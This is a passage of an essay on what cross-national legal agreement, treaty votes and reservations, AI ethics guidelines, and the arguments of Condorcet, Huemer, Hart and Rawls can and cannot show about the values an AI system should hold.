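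Judges mostly arrived at specific norms by adding their own judgment to the survey of laws. The definition of rape in *Kunarac* was precise enough to convict people, but it depended on a view about what rape laws protect. The peremptory norms have the broadest support but the least detail. The annex names torture, for example, without saying which interrogation methods count as torture. The foundling case came closest to drawing a specific norm from a count alone, but it concerned a narrow question that most countries had already answered in their nationality laws.

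A developer could copy parts of these procedures, including the rule on regional representation and the separate test of whether a principle fits its new setting. The arguments over what a survey of legal systems shows are harder to copy. Timor-Leste cited 46 legal systems to show that communications between lawyers and clients are confidential, and Australia answered with a survey of 17 that stressed the exceptions. Judges also publish their reasons, including dissents. A system trained only on the results would learn that duress does not excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, but not that two of the five judges in that case disagreed.

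## Which disagreements does agreement on paper conceal?

A judge who disagrees with a ruling can publish a dissent, but a treaty or UN resolution contains only wording that enough governments were willing to accept, and they may have accepted it because it was vague. On 13 November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, voted on several questions about killing.

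| What governments voted on | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling on states to investigate all unlawful killings and hold those responsible to account | 131 | 0 | 47 |
| Calling for a moratorium on the death penalty | 133 | 33 | 16 |
| Keeping an explicit mention of people killed for their sexual orientation or gender identity | 74 | 69 | 24 |

Excluding abstentions, support was 100% for investigating unlawful killings, 80% for the death penalty moratorium and 52% for naming these victims. *India votes against UN resolution on death penalty moratorium* (Singh, 2026) gives the figures for the moratorium, and *UNGA81* (2026), by the advocacy group ISHR, gives the others.

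The vote on naming gay people was on an amendment from Egypt, which wanted to refer instead to "any other considerations" that put people at heightened risk. A government could have supported Egypt and still wanted its police to investigate every murder. But Egypt's wording would have let each government decide whether gay people were among those at risk. It avoided a dispute about whom the norm protects. The Tang Code's lawmakers differed from modern readers on the same question when a master killed his slave.

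### Why detail costs agreement

Broad agreement on each part of a norm can conceal much narrower agreement on the whole. Suppose a norm consists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and 90% of legal systems accept each answer. If acceptance of each answer is independent of the others, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of systems accept the whole norm. That share would be 90% if the same tenth of systems dissented every time, and zero if a different tenth dissented on each question. It can never be higher than the support for the least popular answer.

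Extra detail can also increase agreement. No country bans all intentional killing, but nearly every country accepts a ban that makes an exception for self-defence. The exception makes the rule longer but less demanding. Agreement falls when the added detail settles a disputed question, as several exceptions to the ban on killing do.

### May the state kill?

Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) sorts countries by their position on the death penalty at the end of 2025.

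| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Abolished for all crimes | 113 |
| Abolished except for exceptional crimes, such as those under military law | 9 |
| Kept in law, but with no executions for at least ten years and an apparent policy against them | 23 |
| Kept for ordinary crimes such as murder | 54 |

These figures have already changed a little. Israel, one of the nine countries in the second row, passed a death penalty law for terrorists in March 2026. Lebanon abolished the death penalty in August, according to a joint statement by the European Union and the Council of Europe, *European and World Day against the Death Penalty, 10 October 2026* (EEAS, 2026).

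A researcher using Amnesty's data could report that 86 countries have the death penalty, because their law allows it for some crime, or that 54 do. Both numbers describe rules rather than outcomes, and only 17 countries are known to have executed anyone in 2025.

Countries that execute people also disagree about which crimes deserve death. Amnesty International reports that 46% of the executions it recorded in 2025 were for drug offences, all in China, Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The European statement says that international law limits the death penalty to the "most serious crimes", meaning extremely grave crimes that involve intentional killing. Singapore's government has long argued that countries have never agreed on that definition.

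India voted against the moratorium. Hindustan Times' *‘Travesty to term it state-inflicted death’* (2026) reports that India objected to any link between court-ordered executions and unlawful ones. A government can sincerely condemn unlawful killing and still hang murderers, because it does not regard a lawful sentence as unlawful killing. Governments can therefore agree to condemn "unlawful" killing, or "murder", while disagreeing about which killings those words cover.

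### May a patient choose to die?

In July 2026, *Asistovanou sebevraždu povoluje jen několik zemí, podobně jako eutanazii* (2026), from the Czech news site Týden.cz, listed ten countries that allow euthanasia, in which someone else ends a patient's life at the patient's request. France would be the eleventh, since its law took effect in August (Henley, 2026, *France's 'aid in dying' law comes into effect after constitutional approval*). But the ten include Portugal, whose law is on hold while parliament revises it, according to Reuters' *Factbox-The legal status of assisted dying in different countries* (2026). The list leaves out Switzerland and several other countries because they allow only assisted suicide, in which the patient performs the final act.

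Even countries that allow assisted dying disagree about who may have it. Reuters lists some of their conditions. Switzerland requires only that the person who helps has no selfish motive. The Netherlands requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and accepts requests from children aged 12 or over, who need a parent's permission until they are 16. Belgium includes patients whose unbearable suffering comes from a psychiatric condition. Canada at first required that death be reasonably foreseeable, but dropped this requirement five years later.

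Chamie (2026), in *People Who Choose to End Their Lives*, describes the euthanasia debate as a conflict between respecting autonomy and relieving suffering on one side and protecting life on the other. Most people on both sides care about all three. If a developer found that every legal system values life and autonomy, the agreement would be real, but the developer still would not know what an AI system should tell a Belgian patient with severe depression who asks about euthanasia.

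### Does anger make a killing less serious?

Legal systems also differ on how much provocation should reduce a killer's punishment. Under a 1957 statute, an English jury could convict a provoked killer of manslaughter instead of murder. In 2009, Parliament replaced this defence with a narrower one, loss of control, under which a partner's infidelity does not count as a trigger. New Zealand abolished its provocation defence the same year.

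Some laws reduce the punishment specifically for a man who kills to protect his family's honour. Article 409 of Iraq's penal code sets a maximum of three years in prison for a man who kills his wife or a close female relative after catching her in adultery. Italy had a reduced sentence for honour killings until 1981, and Lebanon repealed its provision in 2011.

Counting such articles would miss part of the practice, because judges can reach the same result under a general rule about anger. Jordanian courts often did so under an article on crimes committed in a "fit of fury", until parliament restricted its use in 2017. The wording of that article was much like that of other countries' provocation rules.

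Agreement that killing is normally wrong does not settle these exceptions, because each requires a different moral judgement. The death penalty raises the question of whether a person can forfeit the right to life, and assisted dying raises the question of whether a person can waive it. Laws on provocation and honour depend on whose anger deserves sympathy.

### Sharing a word

The philosopher W. B. Gallie explained in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) how people can keep using the same word while disagreeing about what it means. He imagined a sporting championship with no final match and no fixed scoring. Each team plays in its own style, and its supporters insist that it plays best and deserves to be called "the champions". All the supporters mean the title as praise, but no referee can settle which team has earned it.

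Gallie thought that democracy, art and social justice are concepts of this kind. People who call something democratic are usually praising it for an achievement with several parts, such as majority rule, equal citizenship and the power to remove a government. They can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change the ranking. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word.

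Gallie distinguished such disputes from confusion, in which two people use one word for unrelated things. He argued that people in a genuine dispute all trace their concept to an original example whose authority they accept, such as a long tradition of struggles for democracy. This condition is hard to apply across cultures, which may not share an original example.

Dignity seems to be an essentially contested concept in the debate about assisted dying. Supporters say that a dignified death is one the patient controls, while many opponents say that every life has equal dignity, however ill the person is. Defining the word would not settle the dispute, because each side would reject the other's definition. If one country allows euthanasia and another forbids it, but both constitutions protect dignity, a survey of constitutions would record agreement even though the countries disagree about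 what dignity requires.

### Sharing a result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another kind of limited agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree about what to do in a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, three people can support protecting an endangered species even if one believes that people have duties to nature, another wants to keep an ecosystem stable and a third hopes the species will yield a medicine.

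People often accept a general principle, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about whether it covers pornography or racist abuse. Sunstein argued that such agreement on principles is how a divided country can adopt a constitution.

People who agree only on a principle will disagree as soon as they must apply it, while people who agree only on a result can cooperate until the facts change, for instance if scientists learn to make the medicine without the species. In *A, B and C v. Ireland*, judges of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about how much weight to give a shared result, since most states agreed on when to allow abortion but not on when life begins.

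### A declaration without reasons

The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, involved both kinds of agreement. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, asked philosophers and other thinkers from several countries what human rights rest on. In his introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote that someone at a meeting was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

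Maritain's remark is better evidence of how opponents can agree on a text than of what the world's cultures had in common, though people often quote it as proof that different cultures had separately arrived at the same rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who studied the UNESCO survey in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), shows that its replies came mostly from Europe and North America. The UN's drafters also made little use of them.

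The drafters removed reasons for human rights from the text to keep people's support. An early version of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights said that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Some delegates wanted to mention God, while others objected to basing rights on either God or nature. China's delegate, P. C. Chang, favoured leaving both out so that people with different beliefs could accept the article, and the final text mentions neither.

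The drafters also removed details from the right to life. The first draft, by the Canadian lawyer John Humphrey, allowed the state to take a life only as punishment for a crime that carried the death penalty. Other drafters worried that the Declaration would appear to approve of executions. The Soviet Union proposed abolishing the death penalty in peacetime, and Chile and Lebanon wanted to protect life before birth. None of these proposals survived, and Article 3 states only that everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person. Each government could read its own law into those words, so the article's wide support is not evidence of what they thought about executions or abortion.

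The American Anthropological Association had objected to the project in 1947. In a statement written mainly by Melville Herskovits, the Association asked how the Declaration could avoid being a list of Western values. It argued that people develop as individuals through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultural differences. It also claimed that science had found no way to rank cultures.

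The objection had some force, since Britain and France would vote on behalf of colonies whose people had no say. But the drafters were not all Western. Hansa Mehta of India, for instance, persuaded the others to write "all human beings" instead of "all men". The anthropologists' argument was also inconsistent, because it treated respect for cultures as a value everyone should accept. Julian Steward, another anthropologist, pointed out in 1948 that they could not tolerate every culture and also oppose intolerance. The Association endorsed human rights in 1999.

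The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Among the abstainers, Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights in marriage and to the right to change one's religion. Muslim delegates disagreed about the latter, and Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that right on Islamic grounds. South Africa was building apartheid, which violated the articles on equality. The Soviet Union and five other communist states complained, among other things, that the text neglected the sovereignty and duties of the state.

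### Signing with exceptions

Governments later turned parts of the Declaration into treaties, which bind the states that join them. A state can often join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state. Reservations are a rough measure of how much disagreement a long list of members conceals.

The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) has 189 parties, and more than fifty of them have attached reservations or declarations. Some of these reveal little about values, such as the rejection of an article on settling disputes between governments by 38 states, by one widely cited count. Others limit the treaty's central obligations. Saudi Arabia says it need not observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. In India, women's rights depend most on their religion in matters of marriage and family, and India says it will apply the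 provisions on these matters only in line with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs without that community's consent.

CEDAW prohibits reservations that defeat its purpose, but it gives no court the job of striking them out. Several European governments objected that Saudi Arabia's reservation made it impossible to tell what the country had accepted. Saudi Arabia is still counted among the treaty's 189 parties.

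The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child has 196 parties, including every UN member except the United States. More than sixty of them have attached reservations or declarations, some since withdrawn. A few of these concern who counts as a child. Argentina declared that childhood begins at conception, while the United Kingdom declared that the treaty applies only after a live birth. France declared that the child's right to life is no obstacle to its abortion law. All three countries have ratified the same right to life, but they do not all extend it to the unborn.

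Counting reservations can also mislead in the other direction, because a government that plans to ignore a treaty has little reason to seek exceptions from it. In *Qualified Ratification* (2007), the political scientist Eric Neumayer found that liberal democracies attach more reservations to human rights treaties than other states do, which suggests that they expect the treaties to matter. A state that ratifies without reservations may therefore be indifferent to the treaty, and may not agree with it any more than a state that honestly records its objections.

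### Promises that governments do not keep

A government can promise rights in its constitution without any reservations. North Korea's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of speech, assembly and religious belief. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), Law and Versteeg, who had measured how similar the world's constitutions are, compared such promises with about three decades of government conduct. They call a constitution a "sham" if the government fails to deliver the rights in it, and they found large gaps in many countries.

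More than four fifths of constitutions now ban torture, but in *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015), Adam Chilton and Versteeg found no evidence that adopting a ban had meaningfully reduced torture. The effect of a ban is hard to isolate because countries may adopt one for different reasons and at different moments in their history, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

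A dictator who writes free speech into a constitution and then ignores it presumably expects the promise to impress somebody, at home or abroad. The promise may show that his audience values free speech, but not that he does, and the audience could be mostly foreign donors.

### Who agreed?

Even a promise that a government keeps may represent only part of a society. France's National Assembly passed its assisted dying law by 291 votes to 241, according to Российская газета's *Франция стала шестой страной Европы, где легализована эвтаназия* (2026). In Slovenia, 55% of voters supported assisted dying in a consultative referendum in 2024, but more than 53% rejected the resulting law in November 2025, Týden.cz reports. A table of laws would put France and Slovenia on opposite sides, although each country is almost evenly divided.

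Procedure can also determine a country's entry. *Assisted dying and end of life care* (Scobie and Reed, 2026) describes how Britain's House of Commons passed an assisted dying bill for England and Wales, which then ran out of time in the House of Lords. The law stayed the same because the Lords had not finished debating the amendments.

Lawmakers sometimes disagree openly with their voters. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, polls found that most French people wanted to keep it. It has remained abolished ever since, including in years when most citizens disagreed. Voters in a democracy can at least replace their lawmakers. Where people can't, the law may reflect only what the rulers want. Women, who have the most to lose from laws that excuse honour killings, still hold little more than a quarter of the seats in the world's parliaments.

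### The same pattern in AI ethics

Writers of AI principles ran into this problem in the late 2010s, when companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

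Jobin and her colleagues also found that the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Some discussed transparency as a way to reduce harm, while others connected it to democracy. Most of the guidelines came from richer countries and hardly any from Africa or South America, so even the shared vocabulary was less global than it looked.

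In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that the consensus on AI ethics principles could "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Many of the AI guidelines resembled the principles of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. But doctors share the aim of helping patients, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and bodies that can punish misconduct. AI developers had little of this. Mittelstadt concluded that vague principles would let developers choose whichever reading suited them.

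The same tool can be fair in one sense of the word and unfair in another. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will commit another crime. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people would reoffend, and the tool flags 500 people and is right about 350 of them. In group B, 200 of 1,000 would reoffend, and the tool flags 200 and is right about 140. A flag is correct 70% of the time in both groups, so the tool is fair if fairness means that flags are equally reliable for each group. But among people who would not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 150 of 500 in group A (30%) and only 60 of 800 in group B (7.5%). It is therefore unfair if fairness means that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to.

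The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have equally reliable flags in both groups and also equal false positive and false negative rates. Better engineering would not remove this conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. When two organisations publish the same commitment to fairness, one may have asked its engineers for equally reliable flags and the other for equal error rates.

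Later research found more agreement on the words but did not resolve this problem. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and again found that transparency was the most common principle, followed by reliability and fairness. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch et al., 2022) found in a survey that AI practitioners gave such values less importance on average than the American public did, and emphasised different ones. A company's engineers and customers may therefore rank its published principles differently.

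Some people still hope for a common list of values. In an October 2026 interview (Shao 2026, *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity*), Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who advises the British government, said that people share a set of values about what is desirable. He wants AI systems to reflect those values instead of one ethical tradition. He is probably right that most societies would endorse some of the same words, but the drafters of the Universal Declaration already achieved that in 1948.

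### When shared reasons are unnecessary

Sunstein valued incomplete agreement because he thought it allowed people who disagree deeply to live together and show one another respect, since nobody has to give up a religion or a philosophy to settle a practical matter. The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied his idea in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks could support many of the same policies without first settling which concern matters more.

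Some agreements of this kind have worked for decades. When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of the continent, three of those claims overlapped, and other signatories recognised none of them. The treaty leaves all these positions on sovereignty unchanged. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. The governments still disagree about who owns Antarctica, but they have kept it peaceful and shared their research.

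The Antarctic Treaty has advantages over a list of values. Its main rules describe conduct specifically enough for an inspector to see whether a country has broken them. Its members also meet regularly, so when a new issue such as mining or tourism comes up, they can negotiate a rule for it and don't have to work one out from a shared purpose.

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), hoped that cultures could agree on norms of conduct while justifying them in their own ways. But he thought such a consensus would remain fragile unless each side came to understand the other's reasons, because people would eventually need to revise the norms together.

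Agreement on an outcome is therefore enough when people have described the conduct in advance and can meet again if an unexpected case arises. An AI system could rely on such agreement to refuse to help plan a massacre, because every legal system it might consult forbids one, and the refusal is the same whichever reason for the ban is correct. But the system has to answer a patient's question about ending her own life during the conversation, and the governments that agreed on a right to life left that case out in order to reach agreement.

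## If all legal systems agreed, would that show what an AI should value?

Suppose a flawless survey covered every legal order, found that none had copied its rules from another, and showed that they all agree on outcomes, rules and reasons. A developer would then know what people everywhere prohibit, but not whether an AI system ought to prohibit the same things. The philosopher David Hume complained around 1740 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The developer needs a further premise to get from what people prohibit to what an AI should value.

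### Why comparative lawyers hesitate

Comparatists encountered this gap early. The French jurist Raymond Saleilles proposed treating the solution that most legal orders had adopted as a *droit idéal relatif*, or relative ideal law. Michaels asks why majority adoption should suggest that a solution is better. He thinks that even a solution common to every legal order has no intrinsic normative force. Rabel avoided the problem by arguing that evaluation was not strictly part of comparative law.

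Philosophers who began with an ideal had the opposite difficulty. In 1905 the German jurist Gustav Radbruch suggested measuring actual laws against an ideal law based on reason. He accepted that nobody could deduce this ideal by comparing legal systems. But if philosophers can work it out without reading foreign codes, it is unclear what the codes add.

Functional comparison treats two institutions as equivalent if they serve a certain function equally well, so that function cannot also be the basis for preferring one of them. Anyone who prefers New Zealand's accident insurance to English tort law must appeal to something else, such as cost or road safety. Michaels concludes that evaluation is a policy decision, which comparison can inform but not replace.

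*White v Jones* (1995) shows a limit of the method. An Englishman who had cut his daughters out of his will made up with them and told his solicitor to draft a new one. The solicitor delayed, and the man died. The House of Lords ruled that the daughters could sue the solicitor, although he had made no contract with them. The judges discussed what such liability would achieve and looked at several foreign ways of providing it. But as Michaels points out, whether England could adopt any of them depended on how well they fitted English doctrine, and the function could not settle that.

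A value target depends even more on whether the function is worth serving. Roman law and the law of the American South both provided for the return of runaway slaves. A functionalist could show that the two sets of rules were equivalent, and even which was cheaper, without asking whether anyone should return a runaway slave. Michaels warns that comparison can even strengthen our conviction that a goal is necessary, because we see other societies pursuing it by different means.

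### Agreement as evidence

One possible connecting premise is that agreement is evidence of being right. If several doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has more reason to believe it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose that *n* judges, where *n* is odd, answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

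Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as *n* grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
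|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Some legal scholars have used this jury theorem to defend judges who consult foreign law. If a hundred legislatures, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, have reached the same view, a court that disagrees should at least hesitate.

The theorem requires independence, which legal systems often lack. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) examines what happens to such arguments when earlier courts influence later ones. In the extreme case, where 100 courts all follow the first, the effective sample size is 1, so the majority is right only as often as the first court, 60% of the time.

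The judges in the idealised survey don't copy each other, but they could still share a bias. Copied votes add no information, but if a bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong, and a large majority is almost always wrong.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether legal systems are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose all 101 legal systems permit a practice. If the practice is permissible and each system is right 60% of the time, the probability of this unanimity is 0.6¹⁰¹. The probability is the same if the practice is wrong and each system is right only 40% of the time, because each still has a 60% chance of permitting it. The developer therefore needs some other reason to think lawmakers are reliable on the question.

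Lawmakers may also be answering a different question from the developer's. A legislature that leaves adultery out of its criminal code may still think adultery is wrong, but have decided that the police should stay out of people's marriages. The jury theorem applies only if the lawmakers are all trying to answer the developer's question.

### What lawmakers agreed about slavery

Lawmakers who accepted slavery did not always think it right. *Justinian's Institutes*, a textbook the emperor issued in 533, defines the law of nations as the rules that natural reason prescribes and all peoples observe. It includes slavery in this law, along with sale, hire and partnership. It also calls slavery contrary to nature, because by the law of nature everyone was originally born free. Justinian's lawyers evidently saw no contradiction in teaching that all nations accepted slavery and that it was against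 nature.

The US Supreme Court faced the same conflict nearly 1,300 years later. In 1820 an American patrol vessel had seized the *Antelope*, a ship carrying more than 250 captive Africans. Spain and Portugal claimed them as their subjects' property, while the United States government appeared on the captives' behalf. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice Marshall conceded that hardly anyone would deny that the slave trade violated the law of nature. But he thought a judge, unlike a moralist, had to follow the practice of nations, and wrote: "That which has received the assent of all, must be the law of all." The court eventually awarded some of the captives to a Spanish claimant.

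Marshall added that because nations are equal, each can give up a right they all hold by general consent only for itself. The slave trade therefore remained lawful for any country that had not banned it. Similarly, a value target made of prohibitions that every legal system shares would have contained no ban on the slave trade in 1825, however many countries had enacted one, because others still permitted it.

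Marshall was wrong to claim that Europeans and Americans had carried on the slave trade for nearly two centuries without opposition or censure. Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested in 1688, and captives had rebelled on many ships. The "assent of all" meant the assent of governments. Marshall, who owned slaves, suggested how a shared bias could arise when he wrote that familiarity with the trade blunts people's feelings about it.

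### A husband's immunity

Lawmakers also agreed for centuries that a husband who forced his wife to have sex had not raped her. According to the Human Dignity Trust, this exemption rested on the belief that a woman consented on marriage to every future sexual act with her husband. Poland removed the exemption in 1932, but most countries that have done so acted much later. England's judges abolished it in 1991, and in 1993 North Carolina became the last American state to do so.

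Some countries have kept the exemption. Equality Now (2025) found that none of the Arab League's 22 member states explicitly criminalizes marital rape, and that the rape laws of Jordan, Syria and the West Bank specifically exclude sex within marriage. The Human Dignity Trust reports that parts of the Commonwealth also keep the exemption, in full or in a limited form. Many other countries' laws don't mention marital rape, though a court could still convict a husband under a rape law that makes no exception for him. Even so, a developer who included only universal prohibitions would have to leave out marital rape today.

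In both cases the people with the best evidence that the practice was wrong had almost no say in the law. Slaves did not sit in legislatures, and until the twentieth century hardly any women did. Most lawmakers belonged to groups that the rules benefited or at least did not threaten, so their judgments could be biased in the same direction even if they never communicated.

A defender of the epistemic argument could reply that two terrible mistakes don't show that lawmakers are usually wrong. Lawmakers have agreed for just as long that murder and fraud are wrong, and few people would call that a bias. This is a fair point about lawmakers' average reliability, but the developer has to know which of today's agreements resemble the ban on murder and which resemble the acceptance of slavery, and both would appear as unanimous in a table of laws.

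### The direction of change

People now condemn slavery almost everywhere, and no country's law lets one person own another. A sceptic could ask why this agreement deserves more trust than the old one. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer bases his answer on how moral beliefs have changed over time. He does not expect early societies to have agreed.

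Huemer, a moral realist, thinks there are objective moral facts that people can know. He compares ethics with science. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois held that a muskrat made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. This disagreement did not show that the Earth has no true history. Astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about that history because researchers developed reliable methods and other people came to accept the results.

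Huemer finds a similar pattern in morality. Over the centuries, people have moved towards what he calls liberalism, which means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. European murder rates fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments stopped torturing suspected witches, abolished slavery and gave women the vote. Huemer argues that these changes are too consistent to be random and too fast for genetic evolution. He thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually been discovering that liberal values are correct.

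In the process he describes, a few people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and argue for a modest reform, so no one needs to see the whole moral truth. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for most religions but not for atheists. Tolerating atheists would have been too far from the norms of seventeenth-century England. Once people accepted the toleration Locke wanted, later reformers could extend it.

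Critics can explain much of this without moral facts. The trends influenced one another, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than Huemer suggests. For example, Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who organised the first American women's rights convention, met at an anti-slavery conference in 1840. Governments also copied one another and faced similar economic changes, such as the growth of wage labour, which offered an alternative to slavery. Huemer calls the economic explanation speculative and says it would not explain why women gained the vote or torture declined.

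If recognising a moral truth were enough to end slavery, though, it is hard to see why well over a thousand years passed between Justinian's statement that everyone was originally born free and the first general abolitions. Huemer can reply that self-interest and habit held people back. But then the explanation of why slavery ended when it did has to include whatever weakened those obstacles, which may have been economic or political.

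A realist and a sceptic can both explain the end of the marital rape exemption. Countries with more women's rights organisations have tended to make marital rape a crime sooner. A realist would say that these organisations helped lawmakers see a wrong they had overlooked, and a sceptic would say that women gained the power to protect their own interests. Either way, the direction of change seems better evidence than a count of laws at one time, because a law that people have changed after hearing from those it harmed has been tested in a way the old exemption never was.

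Huemer's argument does not support aligning an AI system with existing agreement. If he is right, the present consensus contains uncorrected errors, and progress depends on people who depart from it. An AI system aligned with the consensus of 1700 would have sided with Locke against tolerating atheists. Building the direction of change into a system would also be difficult, because people disagree about where it leads. Opponents of abortion say that equal respect should now extend to the fetus, while supporters say that it requires letting women decide.

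### What every society needs

The second connecting premise avoids the question of moral truth. Some rules may be universal because no society could last without them, which gives anyone who wants society to last a reason to keep them. H. L. A. Hart made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called these rules the minimum content of natural law.

Hart assumes that people generally want to survive and lists five facts about them. He imagines how these facts could have been different. If people had shells that protected them from attack, for example, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would disappear.

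| Hart's fact about human beings | What it gives people reason to have | Is it true of an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| They are vulnerable to attack | Limits on violence | Only partly. People can shut a system down or damage its hardware, but they can also restore it from a copy |
| They are approximately equal in strength and ability | Mutual restraint and compromise, since even the strongest person must sleep | Not necessarily. A system can run as thousands of copies that never sleep |
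| Their altruism is limited | Rules that restrain them, which angels would not need and devils would not follow | It depends on the system's training |
| Their resources are limited | Some form of property, and rules that make promises binding | Yes, though it needs chips and electricity and not food |
| Their understanding and strength of will are limited | Punishment for those who would otherwise break the rules | Systems make mistakes, but prison is no threat to them |

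This argument gets from fact to norm through an explicit premise about what people want. It also explains why bans on killing, theft and fraud are so widespread without assuming that lawmakers have insight into moral truth. But it shows only that people have reason to adopt such rules if they want to survive together.

Hart saw that a society can survive without protecting everyone in it. He mentions slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa under apartheid, where the rulers protected some people and oppressed others. Slave owners need rules against killing one another and enough force to control the slaves. The facts that explain the shared ban on murder are therefore also compatible with shared acceptance of slavery.

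People would remain vulnerable in a world full of invulnerable machines, so they would still have reason to want every powerful agent to follow a rule against killing. Developers can take that rule from Hart's list with some confidence. But an AI system might not share the reason Hart gives humans for following it. He argues that people restrain themselves partly because they need others to do the same, and an agent that nobody could hurt would gain little from mutual restraint.

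Hart noticed that large differences in strength already weaken law between states, because weaker states can't reliably punish strong ones. In 1751, Hume considered a more extreme case, in which people lived alongside rational creatures too weak to resist them or to make them feel the effects of the creatures' resentment. He wrote that the laws of humanity would require people to treat the creatures gently, but justice would not restrain them. Hume imagined humans as the stronger party. If AI systems became the stronger party, a system that obeyed the law only for mutual advantage would have no reason of its own to respect anybody's rights. Developers would need it to value the people the rules protect, and Hart's five facts cannot supply that value.

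### What people who disagree could accept

The third possible premise is political. Even if nobody can prove which values are correct, developers might owe it to people to use principles they could accept. The philosopher John Rawls developed this idea for democratic countries in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people would always disagree about religion and morality, so the state should rely on principles of justice that people with different views can each endorse for their own reasons, rather than impose one group's complete view of life on everyone. He called this agreement an overlapping consensus.

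John Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other only because neither side was strong enough to win, and many on each side would have suppressed the other if the balance had changed. In an overlapping consensus, people support toleration on principle and would keep it even if their side became dominant. Two countries with identical laws on religious freedom could therefore differ, one having a consensus and the other a truce.

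Gabriel applies this approach to AI. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines, because many people would reject whichever theory the developers chose. He considers three ways of finding such principles: looking for a global overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's actual views through procedures such as voting.

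Acceptability in this sense depends on the reasons each person affected by a rule would have for rejecting it, including people who had no part in making it, rather than on whether governments already agree on the rule. In 1750 the colonial powers agreed on allowing the slave trade, but nobody could have justified it to the people in the ships. A ban on the trade was acceptable long before most governments agreed to it. Rawls warned against building principles of justice as a compromise among whatever views happen to be influential, because the result would reflect who has power. A list of rules common to existing laws would have the same fault.

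This argument gives better answers about slavery and marital rape than the other two, but it relies on a value of its own. Rawls required principles to be acceptable only to reasonable people, by which he meant roughly people willing to live on fair terms with others as free and equal citizens. A slaveholder's objection to abolition does not count, because he refuses to treat slaves as equals. That seems right, but a developer who adopts this test has already decided that people are equals, rather than learning it from a survey of laws.

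Rawls doubted that he could extend his full theory to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed a shorter list of human rights that some non-liberal societies could also respect. The list includes freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not the equal liberty for all religions that he expected of a democracy. A developer who wants a global consensus must also choose between including more societies and asking more of each.

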